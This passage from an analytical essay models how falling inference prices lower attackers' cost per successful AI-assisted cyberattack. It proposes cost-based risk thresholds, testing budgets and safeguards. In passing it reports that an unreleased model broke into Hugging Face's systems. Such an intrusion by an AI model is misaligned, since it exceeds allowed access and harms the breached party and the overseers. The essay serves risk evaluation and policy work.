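Attackers might not wait long for prices to fall even if AI companies stopped undercutting each other and chips stopped improving. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of competition by looking only at open models, then divided out the gains from better hardware. The remaining price decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms.

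### The time until a cost crosses the line

Let *C*₀ be today's expected cost per success, *C*\* the threshold and *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years, a success costs *C*₀/*g*ᵗ. Setting that equal to *C*\* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*\*) / ln(*g*)

The table shows how long it would take to reach a $1,000 threshold.

| Yearly fall | Basis | From $10,000 | From $100,000 |
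|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's index of list prices | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

An error in the starting cost can shift the date an attack crosses the threshold by less than an error in how fast prices fall. In the earlier example, two successes in 100 attempts at $1 each gave a range of $14 to $182 per success. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, and prices fall 13-fold in a year at Epoch AI's average rate, so this uncertainty shifts the date by one year. Assuming that prices fall 3-fold a year instead of 13-fold delays the date for the $100,000 attack by 2.4 years.

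The formula assumes a constant rate, but Epoch AI found that prices fall more slowly the longer a capability has been available. If the rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the cost of an attack that had just become possible would fall from $100,000 to $1,000 in about 1.4 years. For an attack that had already been possible for two years, the same drop would take about three years at 4.7-fold a year. An evaluator who used the 13-fold average would expect the new attack to reach $1,000 about five months too late.

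### Costs that don't fall

Cheaper inference reduces only the part of the bill that goes on inference. Suppose each success also needs *K* dollars of spending on other things, such as staff, equipment or delivery. The total after *t* years is *C*₀/*g*ᵗ + *K*, where *C*₀ now covers inference alone, and the crossing time becomes

*t* = ln(*C*₀/(*C*\* − *K*)) / ln(*g*)

With $100,000 of inference and a $1,000 threshold, this gives:

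| Other costs per success | 13-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| $500 | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| $900 | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| $1,000 or more | Never | Never |

Costs other than inference hardly delay the total's fall below the threshold until they take up most of the threshold. If they equal or exceed the threshold, even free inference can't bring the total below it. That would happen with a $70 threshold for political persuasion, where the model accounted for only about $1 of the $74 per voter and other costs made up the remaining $73.

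But a more capable model can also reduce *K*, because many of these costs recur with every attempt. If each attempt requires a $1,000 check, for example, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% would cut the cost of checking from $100,000 per success to $2,000. That cost could never fall below $1,000, because every success requires at least one check. Before deciding that an attack will stay expensive, an evaluator should therefore ask which costs would remain if every attempt worked.

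### Why the cost can drop suddenly

For inference alone, the cost per success is

price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, so a success costs $100 on average. Its successor costs 20% less per token, uses a third fewer tokens and succeeds 10% of the time. A success now costs $5.33, almost 19 times less. The higher success rate reduces the cost by a factor of 10, and the other two changes together reduce it by a factor of less than 2.

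McFadyen and colleagues examined how newer models tend to improve on earlier ones, using six benchmarks. On all six, newer models solved tasks that earlier ones couldn't. For tasks they could solve, newer models succeeded in a larger share of attempts on five benchmarks but needed fewer output tokens on only four.

On capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in all three ways, and they improved more on the harder tasks. The larger token savings on harder tasks are less certain than the other results. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model had solved, newer models still used fewer tokens, but the difference in savings between hard and easy tasks became less stable.

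Higher reliability can make success much cheaper when a model rarely succeeds, but the possible savings shrink as the success rate rises. If a model already succeeds half the time, higher reliability can at most halve the cost per success.

The crossing-time formula fails when a new model is the first to solve something, because without an earlier success there is no *C*₀ to start from. Suppose evaluators have spent $30,000 without a success, which by the rule of three suggests a cost of at least $10,000 per success. If they treated $10,000 as today's cost and assumed a 13-fold yearly fall, they would expect the cost to reach $500 in about 14 months. But the next model might succeed for $500 as soon as it is released. One release can change a lot, as when Mythos Preview produced 181 Firefox exploits compared with two from Opus 4.6.

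Even for work that models can already do, the price falls in steps. Zhu found that half of the index's total fall over 19 months happened in February and September 2025, and that the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Existing models' prices barely moved, so the drops came when new models went on sale. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the decline to new models rather than price cuts. An evaluator who concludes after six months without a change that the trend has ended could be wrong within a week if a new model is released.

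### Dollars, tokens, operations or human labour

An evaluator could measure cost in something other than dollars, but each alternative removes only some of the sources of these changes.

| Unit | What it keeps stable | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The comparison with an attacker's budget | Discounts, subsidies and stolen access |
| Tokens | The amount of text one particular model needs | Price changes and cheaper rival models |
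| Computing operations | The amount of computation, whatever anyone charges for it | Better algorithms and better use of hardware |
| Share of a human's cost | The comparison with hiring someone | Whether the attacker can afford either |

Attackers spend dollars, but they may not pay the list price. Zhu notes that bulk discounts and private agreements can bring the real price below it. AI companies may also sell below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, objects that investors' money makes AI look cheaper than it is. That matters for measuring technical progress, but an attacker still pays the subsidised price. If the subsidies ended and prices doubled, that would undo only about three months of a 13-fold yearly fall.

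Stolen and illegally resold access can matter more than falling prices. A criminal who buys access at a tenth of the list price pays today what honest customers would pay in about 11 months if prices kept falling at the same rate. With a stolen account, the tokens may cost nothing, though the attacker still has to get the account and may lose it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no single price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A card drawing 500 watts uses about $1.80 of electricity a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who already owns the card can keep making attempts all day for that amount, and no company can block them. But the card may be slow, so an attacker in a hurry might still pay for access to a faster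 model.

Readers can use token counts to recalculate the dollar cost when a model's price changes, but only if evaluators count each kind of token separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It also lists a 90% discount on cached tokens (text the model has already processed), which brings their price to $1 per million. An agent uses many cached tokens because it rereads its own history at every step.

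TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* describes a price cut that didn't change the main prices. Input and output tokens still cost $10 and $50 per million, while cached tokens fell from $1 to 25 cents per million. Ignoring the fee for storing text in the cache, an attempt that uses 9.7 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $16.70 with Fable 5 and about $9.43 with Fable 5.1, or 44% less.

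Those prices fell in November, when Fable 5.2 came out at $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That is a 20% cut in five months, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall would have cut them by 66% over the same period. An evaluator who tracked only the price of Anthropic's top models would miss most of the decline, which comes from cheaper models becoming able to do what the top models used to do.

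A token count for one model also becomes harder to use over time. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after 16 months. After that, nobody can buy that version's tokens or repeat the test.

Counting computing operations avoids questions of price, subsidy and theft. But the number of operations an attack needs will fall as algorithms improve, and outsiders usually can't count operations inside a closed model. Operations also differ in how much useful work they yield. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That is a gain of almost 80% in agent work per unit of computing capacity, which a count of operations would not show.

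Comparing the model's cost with a human specialist's shows whether the model saves the attacker money. At the $500,000 annual salary Google DeepMind's researchers assumed in their study of attack costs, an exploit that takes a specialist a month costs about $42,000. If the model produced it for $2,000 in fees, it would cost about 5% as much. Human pay changes slowly, so changes in this ratio mostly reflect changes in the model.

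The ratio of the model's cost to the human cost can still mislead. If a model does a $10 million job for 1% of the human cost, the job still costs $100,000, which is too much for many attackers. Specialists also use AI, so if a model halves the cost of working without a specialist but also halves the time a specialist needs, a ratio of 5% stays at 5% while both options become cheaper. And a novice who can't find or trust a criminal specialist doesn't have the human option at any price. An estimate of the human cost therefore needs to specify the kind of worker, the date and the tools used.

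### Keeping a threshold up to date

The easiest improvement is to date each cost measurement, but the threshold should stay fixed in dollars, because attackers' budgets don't shrink when tokens get cheaper. If a developer lowered a $1,000 threshold in step with token prices, the measured cost of an attack would stay above the threshold even as more people became able to afford it.

Readers can also use the date to estimate when a result will expire. If a success costs $20,000 today, a 13-fold yearly fall in prices would bring that cost to $1,000 in 14 months. At the 75-fold rate for new capabilities, the same drop would take about eight months. The shorter period is safer to assume for a capability that has only just appeared.

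Alternatively, the developer can act before the measured cost falls to the threshold. The margin has to cover the fall expected before the next test, which is a factor of *g* raised to the number of years until then. At 13-fold a year, a developer with a $1,000 threshold should act at $3,600 if it tests every six months, or at $13,000 if it tests once a year.

Longer gaps also make each test more expensive if the model never succeeds. By the rule of three, evaluators have to spend about three times the cost they want to rule out. With a 13-fold yearly fall and a $1,000 threshold, the testing budget would look like this:

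| Tests per year | Cost to rule out | Spending per test | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,000 | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| 2 | $3,600 | $10,800 | $21,600 |
| 3 | $2,400 | $7,100 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $1,900 | $5,700 | $22,800 |
| 12 | $1,240 | $3,700 | $44,600 |

Two to four tests a year cost about the same, and much less than one large test or twelve small ones. In general, the cheapest number of tests per year is about ln(*g*), which is 2.6 when *g* is 13 and 4.3 when *g* is 75. These totals leave out staff time. Including it would favour fewer tests.

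A threshold set as a share of human cost would need fewer adjustments for inflation or differences in pay between countries. It would still need a margin, because the model's cost would fall with inference prices. If those prices fell 13-fold a year, a model that costs as much as a specialist today would cost 1% as much in 1.8 years.

Evaluators need to test new models, including cheap ones and rivals' open-weight ones, because most price falls come from them. Retesting an old model mostly confirms its price, which anyone can look up. A margin based on the average trend also can't allow for a release that makes a previously impossible attack possible for $500. To catch that, evaluators have to test each new model before attackers can use it.

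## How could a risk threshold be written in attacker cost?

None of the three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, appears to have written an attacker-cost threshold for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their published policies and looks for a common measure that outsiders could check. It uses expected harm instead of attacker cost, but attacker cost fits naturally into the calculation.

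### Current thresholds

The table paraphrases the three companies' thresholds. None includes a cost or a success rate.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, build exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
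| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None | Not applicable |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI is revising that framework. As background, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes outlined in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, and don't change how the company measures cyber ability. In September, OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical to classify GPT-6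 Astra. At the end of that month, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

Google DeepMind's wording hasn't changed since the version that Anterola and colleagues compared. The latest update to its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026.

Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned models that could "significantly enhance or automate" destructive attacks, but left the exact threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues report that the company dropped this category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills, but its policy doesn't commit it to act on the results. It can still choose to act on them, and it did keep Mythos Preview from the public.

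Other developers don't give figures either. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, lists the thresholds that six member companies had in January, and none includes a cost or a rate. The group describes a shared view that a model becomes critical when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need. Cost is part of that view, but nobody has said how large the reduction must be.

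OpenAI has a second set of cyber levels, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls these levels "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no numbers. The middle level covers substantial help to "small organizations", which suggests a budget.

Google DeepMind has come closest to a cost threshold, though for a different risk. One of its levels applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A model that could do the work only at many times the researchers' cost would not reach that level.

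### Where cost enters an estimate of harm

For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempted attacks in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm is calculated once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. The difference, summed over all types of attack, is the harm that the model adds.

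The formula doesn't include what attackers pay, but that helps determine *N*. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts a year at $10 each, for $1 million in total. If 1% succeed, each of the 1,000 successes costs attackers $1,000. If each success does $20,000 of harm, the total harm is $20 million. If the price of an attempt then falls to $1, a success costs $100, and the total harm depends on what attackers do with the savings.

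| Attackers' response | Total spending | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same number of attempts | $100,000 | 1,000 | $20 million |
| Spend the same amount | $1 million | 10,000 | $200 million |
| Spend twice as much | $2 million | 20,000 | $400 million |

The number of successes equals total spending divided by the expected cost per success. If spending stays the same, a tenfold fall in that cost means ten times the harm. But attackers might keep making the same number of attempts if something else limits them, such as the time it takes to turn stolen access into money. They might also spend more if the lower cost makes new victims profitable.

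Those new victims would be worth less to the attacker than the old ones, so *h* would probably fall as *N* rose. But the harm to a victim can be much greater than the attacker's gain, as when a thief encrypts a company's files to collect a small ransom.

Anterola and colleagues have no measurement of how attackers respond to price, and assume that AI adds some fraction to the existing number of attacks. They had to estimate that existing number by working backwards, choosing figures for ten types of attack so that the total matched an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime costs. That estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

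They suggest replacing their assumptions with data from victim surveys, breach records, ransomware tracking and insurance claims. Such data would improve the count of attacks, but victims rarely know what an attacker spent. To find the effect of price, researchers would also have to compare attacks before and after a price drop. They could check whether attacks on the kinds of flaw that a cheap new model can exploit become more common relative to attacks on other flaws.

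With these assumptions, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Almost three-quarters of that comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, but the estimate leaves out any benefit to defenders. Excluding these attacks entirely would still leave about $18 billion of harm a year.

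They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's AI safety law. That threshold applies to a single incident, so the comparison with annual totals is rough. To bring the added harm down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. If attackers' spending stayed the same, making each success about 68 times as expensive would have the same effect. The 68 is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, but the conversion shows how a developer could turn a limit on harm into a minimum cost per success.

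### One curve, read in two directions

A model's chance of success usually rises with the amount spent on it. Suppose an attacker has a 29% chance of at least one success after spending $500, 50% after $1,000, and 75% after $2,000. An evaluator could fix the budget at $1,000 and report a 50% chance or, equivalently, fix the chance at 50% and report a cost of $1,000.

A success-rate rule and a cost rule are equivalent if they use the same budget and the same chance of success. For example, a model has at least a 50% chance of success on a $1,000 budget exactly when reaching a 50% chance costs no more than $1,000. The rules can disagree when their budgets or chances of success differ, usually because evaluators report the success rate of one attempt under a limit they chose for their own convenience.

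As models improve, though, the cost of a 50% chance of success can remain informative after the chance of success on a fixed budget has almost stopped changing. If the cost of a 50% chance falls from $1,000 to $200, the chance of success on a $1,000 budget rises from 50% to 97%. If the cost then halves to $100, that chance rises only to 99.9%.

A third option is to compare the model's cost with a human's, roughly as Google DeepMind does for AI research. An evaluator could also look for the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person. If a model beats hired specialists on budgets up to $5,000 and loses on larger ones, it mainly helps attackers who have no more than $5,000 to spend. There is no such limit if the model wins at every budget.

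Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators would run a model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if the model completed the whole attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero". GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model from before 2026 had completed it.

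The rule requires the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt. But any success puts the lower end above zero (one success in ten attempts gives 0.25%), so a single success still triggers the rule.

The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger the rule about 10% of the time in a test of 10 attempts and 63% of the time in a test of 100. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number in advance but don't propose one. Any number implies a maximum cost per success, even if the rule doesn't name it. One success in 10 attempts means at most a billion tokens per success, and one in 100 means at most 10 billion. The rule would be clearer if it stated this cost.

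### A sample threshold

The invented threshold below is for wide-net attackers. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards before a general release.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Full control of at least one small company's network, starting from the internet |
| Attacker's budget | $1,000, including model fees, servers and paid tools but not the attacker's own time |
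| Required chance of success | 50% |
| Allowed attempts | As many as the budget buys, each on a network drawn at random from a private test set with normal defences running |
| Verifier | A hidden flag for the evaluators. The model sees only what a real intruder would see, and the budget covers any checks it makes |
| Date | Prices on the day of the test. The result expires after six months |
| Safety margin | A factor of 11, so evaluators test with a budget of $11,000 |
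| Burden of proof | The model is below the threshold only if the tests rule out a 50% chance with 95% confidence |

The harmful outcome has to be difficult to achieve. Models already solve many capture-the-flag challenges for a few dollars, so a developer would learn nothing new from a $1,000 threshold for those.

Irregular thinks wide-net groups can afford $1,000 for an operation. RAND, a research organisation, has sorted attackers into classes by their resources and abilities, and these could also be used to set budgets. But RAND designed the classes for groups trying to steal models from AI companies, so Anterola and colleagues had to change the resource profiles when they adapted them to attacks on other victims. Their five classes range from low-skill attackers who try many targets up to states, and a regulator could set a separate budget for each.

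The safety margin combines two factors. The first is 3.6, which is how much prices fall in six months at the average rate that Epoch AI found. The second is 3, which is a guess that allows for attackers who have better tools than the evaluators.

The burden of proof follows a precaution that OpenAI took when it treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This burden also sets a minimum budget for the test. A 50% chance of success after spending $11,000 means an expected cost of about $15,900 per success. By the rule of three, evaluators who see no successes have to spend three times that, or about $48,000, to rule out a cost that low. A large AI company could easily afford this twice a year.

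### Two models with opposite results

Suppose evaluators test two models. Model A succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts, which cost $5 each. Model B is more skilled but much more expensive. It succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, which cost $20,000 each on average, and every successful attempt costs at least $15,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Expected cost per success | $250 | $50,000 |
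| Crosses a 20% success-rate threshold | No | Yes |
| Crosses the sample cost threshold | Yes | No |

Model A crosses the cost threshold even without the safety margin. A budget of $1,000 buys 200 attempts, which have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Model A's estimated success rate is based on only four successes, but even at the bottom of its Wilson interval, 0.8%, the chance would be 79%.

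Model B stays below the cost threshold because it doesn't succeed within the $11,000 test budget in any of its 20 attempts. Counting only the first $11,000 of each attempt, it spent $220,000 without a success, far more than the $48,000 that the burden of proof requires.

Each rule misses a serious risk. If a thousand people each spent $1,000 on Model A, they would break into about 4,000 networks, yet a 20% success-rate threshold would allow the developer to release it without new safeguards. None of those people could afford an attempt with Model B. But a gang with $60,000 and three tries at one valuable company would have at most about a 6% chance of breaking in with Model A and up to a 78% chance with Model B.

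The 78% figure depends on Model B's attempts at one network being independent. If Model B always breaks into the same 40% of networks and always fails on the others, the gang's chance stays at 40% no matter how many times it tries.

### Too precise?

No one knows enough about cybercrime to show that a model becomes dangerous when a successful attack costs $1,000 but not when it costs $3,000. A developer that sets the threshold wrong could release a harmful model or hold back a useful one. Anterola and colleagues rejected a specific success rate, such as 5%, partly for this reason. They thought people would dispute any particular value more easily than a line between no successes and some.

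Words such as "significant" leave the same judgment to whoever applies them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes the companies' thresholds subjective and hard to compare. In passages that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic says it found it hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also says that if the higher threshold is read literally, "many models already" give significant help, which was not what it had meant.

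Publishing the threshold as a number makes the judgment visible, so critics can argue for $3,000 instead and show which models that would affect. Evaluators can also report their estimate of attacker cost as a range. If the range includes the threshold, the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

A success costs $250 on the test networks, but statistics from those tests can't establish the cost of attacking real companies, which have different software and staff who may notice an intruder. The evaluators' confidence interval covers only chance variation in the tests, so it isn't a range for the cost of real-world attacks.

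### Attackers with better tools

Attackers may get more out of a model than its testers did. Google DeepMind expects that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. OpenAI treats the ability it sees in one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

Underestimating attackers in this way distorts a cost threshold more than a success-rate threshold. If an attacker's software doubles the success rate and halves the cost of an attempt, the expected cost per success falls by a factor of 4, which is more than the factor of 3 in the sample threshold.

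To get better evidence than a guess, a developer could use Schechter's idea of a market. It could share its measured cost with vetted outside testers and pay anyone who achieves a success for less. If experienced testers tried hard and none got below a third of that cost, a factor of 3 would look reasonable. If one got it down to a tenth, the developer would know that its own evaluators had missed something.

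After release, the company could also estimate how much the attackers it catches spent. These figures would be biased, because the most careful attackers would be the hardest to catch. But if several known attackers had succeeded for less than the evaluators' lowest estimate, the company could still conclude that the margin was too small.

### Prices that developers control

AI companies set their own prices, so a developer could raise them to keep a model above a cost threshold. Model A's prices would have to rise more than 60-fold, which would drive away nearly every customer. But a 6% price rise would bring a model that costs $15,000 per success up to the $15,900 threshold.

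A lasting price rise legitimately raises the cost of an attack, because attackers have to pay it too. But that cost can fall again if the company later cuts the price, gives large customers private discounts or loses control of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. A rule could deal with much of this by using the lowest price any customer pays or the estimated cost of running the model, whichever is lower. It could also require the company to check any planned price cut against the latest test results.

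Such a requirement would slow price cuts that help everyone, including defenders. But it would matter only near the threshold. If each success with a model costs an attacker $200,000, the developer can halve the model's price without a new review.

The company could also make the test expensive, for instance by choosing agent software that wastes tokens. Success-rate tests have a similar weakness, because a developer can lower the score by choosing a small token budget. Anterola and colleagues would therefore keep both the token budget and the software fixed. For a cost threshold, evaluators should try several setups and use the cost of the cheapest.

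An independent party would have to check the prices and setups. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can enforce a shared threshold across companies. California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so the state could act against a company that ignored a cost threshold in its framework, but it couldn't force a company to adopt one.

### Harm too severe to price

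A cost threshold measures only what an attack costs the attacker, so it doesn't put a price on victims' lives. It does imply that a model is acceptable if attacks using it cost enough, but for the worst outcomes there may be no cost high enough.

Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and a success costs $1 billion on average. Ten groups try each year with only $1 million each, so each has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The expected harm is about $10 billion a year, which is an intolerable risk even though a success costs a thousand times what any of the groups can spend.

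A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because nobody could test it. To show that a success costs more than $1 billion, evaluators would have to spend about $3 billion without seeing one. For many of the worst outcomes, they also couldn't safely or legally run the complete task. They would have to test steps separately and act on early signs of progress, which would be a capability threshold like those companies already use.

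Anterola and colleagues ran into a related problem with biological weapons. They planned to measure harm in casualties but found too little evidence to propose any threshold. Most of the tests they reviewed cover the stages where an attacker needs information, and there is no agreed way to test how AI affects the later, practical stages.

Cost can still help describe who might attempt such an attack. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help given to "low to medium resourced actors". Stating a budget for those actors would make the wording clearer without suggesting that the attack becomes acceptable above some price.

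### Adding a single-attempt success rate

A developer could set both a cost threshold and a success-rate threshold, and add safeguards either when a model crosses both or when it crosses at least one. Models A and B each cross only one threshold, so neither would get new safeguards under the first rule, although each is dangerous to someone, and both would get them under the second.

Requiring both would avoid some false alarms, such as the one raised by GPT-5.6 Sol's low cost per success on Cybench, where it refused most attempts. But evaluators can also avoid that one by testing models with their safeguards switched off, which is also how they find out whether safeguards are needed.

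If crossing the threshold once is enough to require safeguards, more models will need them, and they will burden honest users. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it expected the protections to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work.

Thresholds for both wide-net and single-target attackers can be written as a 50% chance of success within a given budget and number of attempts. The sample threshold for wide-net attackers sets a small budget and doesn't limit the number of attempts. A threshold for single-target attackers could allow $1 million but only three attempts at the same guarded network. Model A would stay below that threshold, and Model B would cross it if its attempts were independent enough. If only one attempt is allowed and the budget is large enough to pay for it, the threshold becomes an ordinary success rate.

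Knowing which threshold a model has crossed also helps the developer choose safeguards. An attacker using Model A needs an average of 50 attempts per success, which gives the developer many chances to notice. If the developer bans each account after 10 attempts and a new account costs $50, each success requires about five accounts, and the cost per success doubles from $250 to $500. Stricter detection would raise it further. An attacker using Model B needs only two or three attempts. The same ban would usually come too late, so the developer would do better to check who its users are before giving them access.
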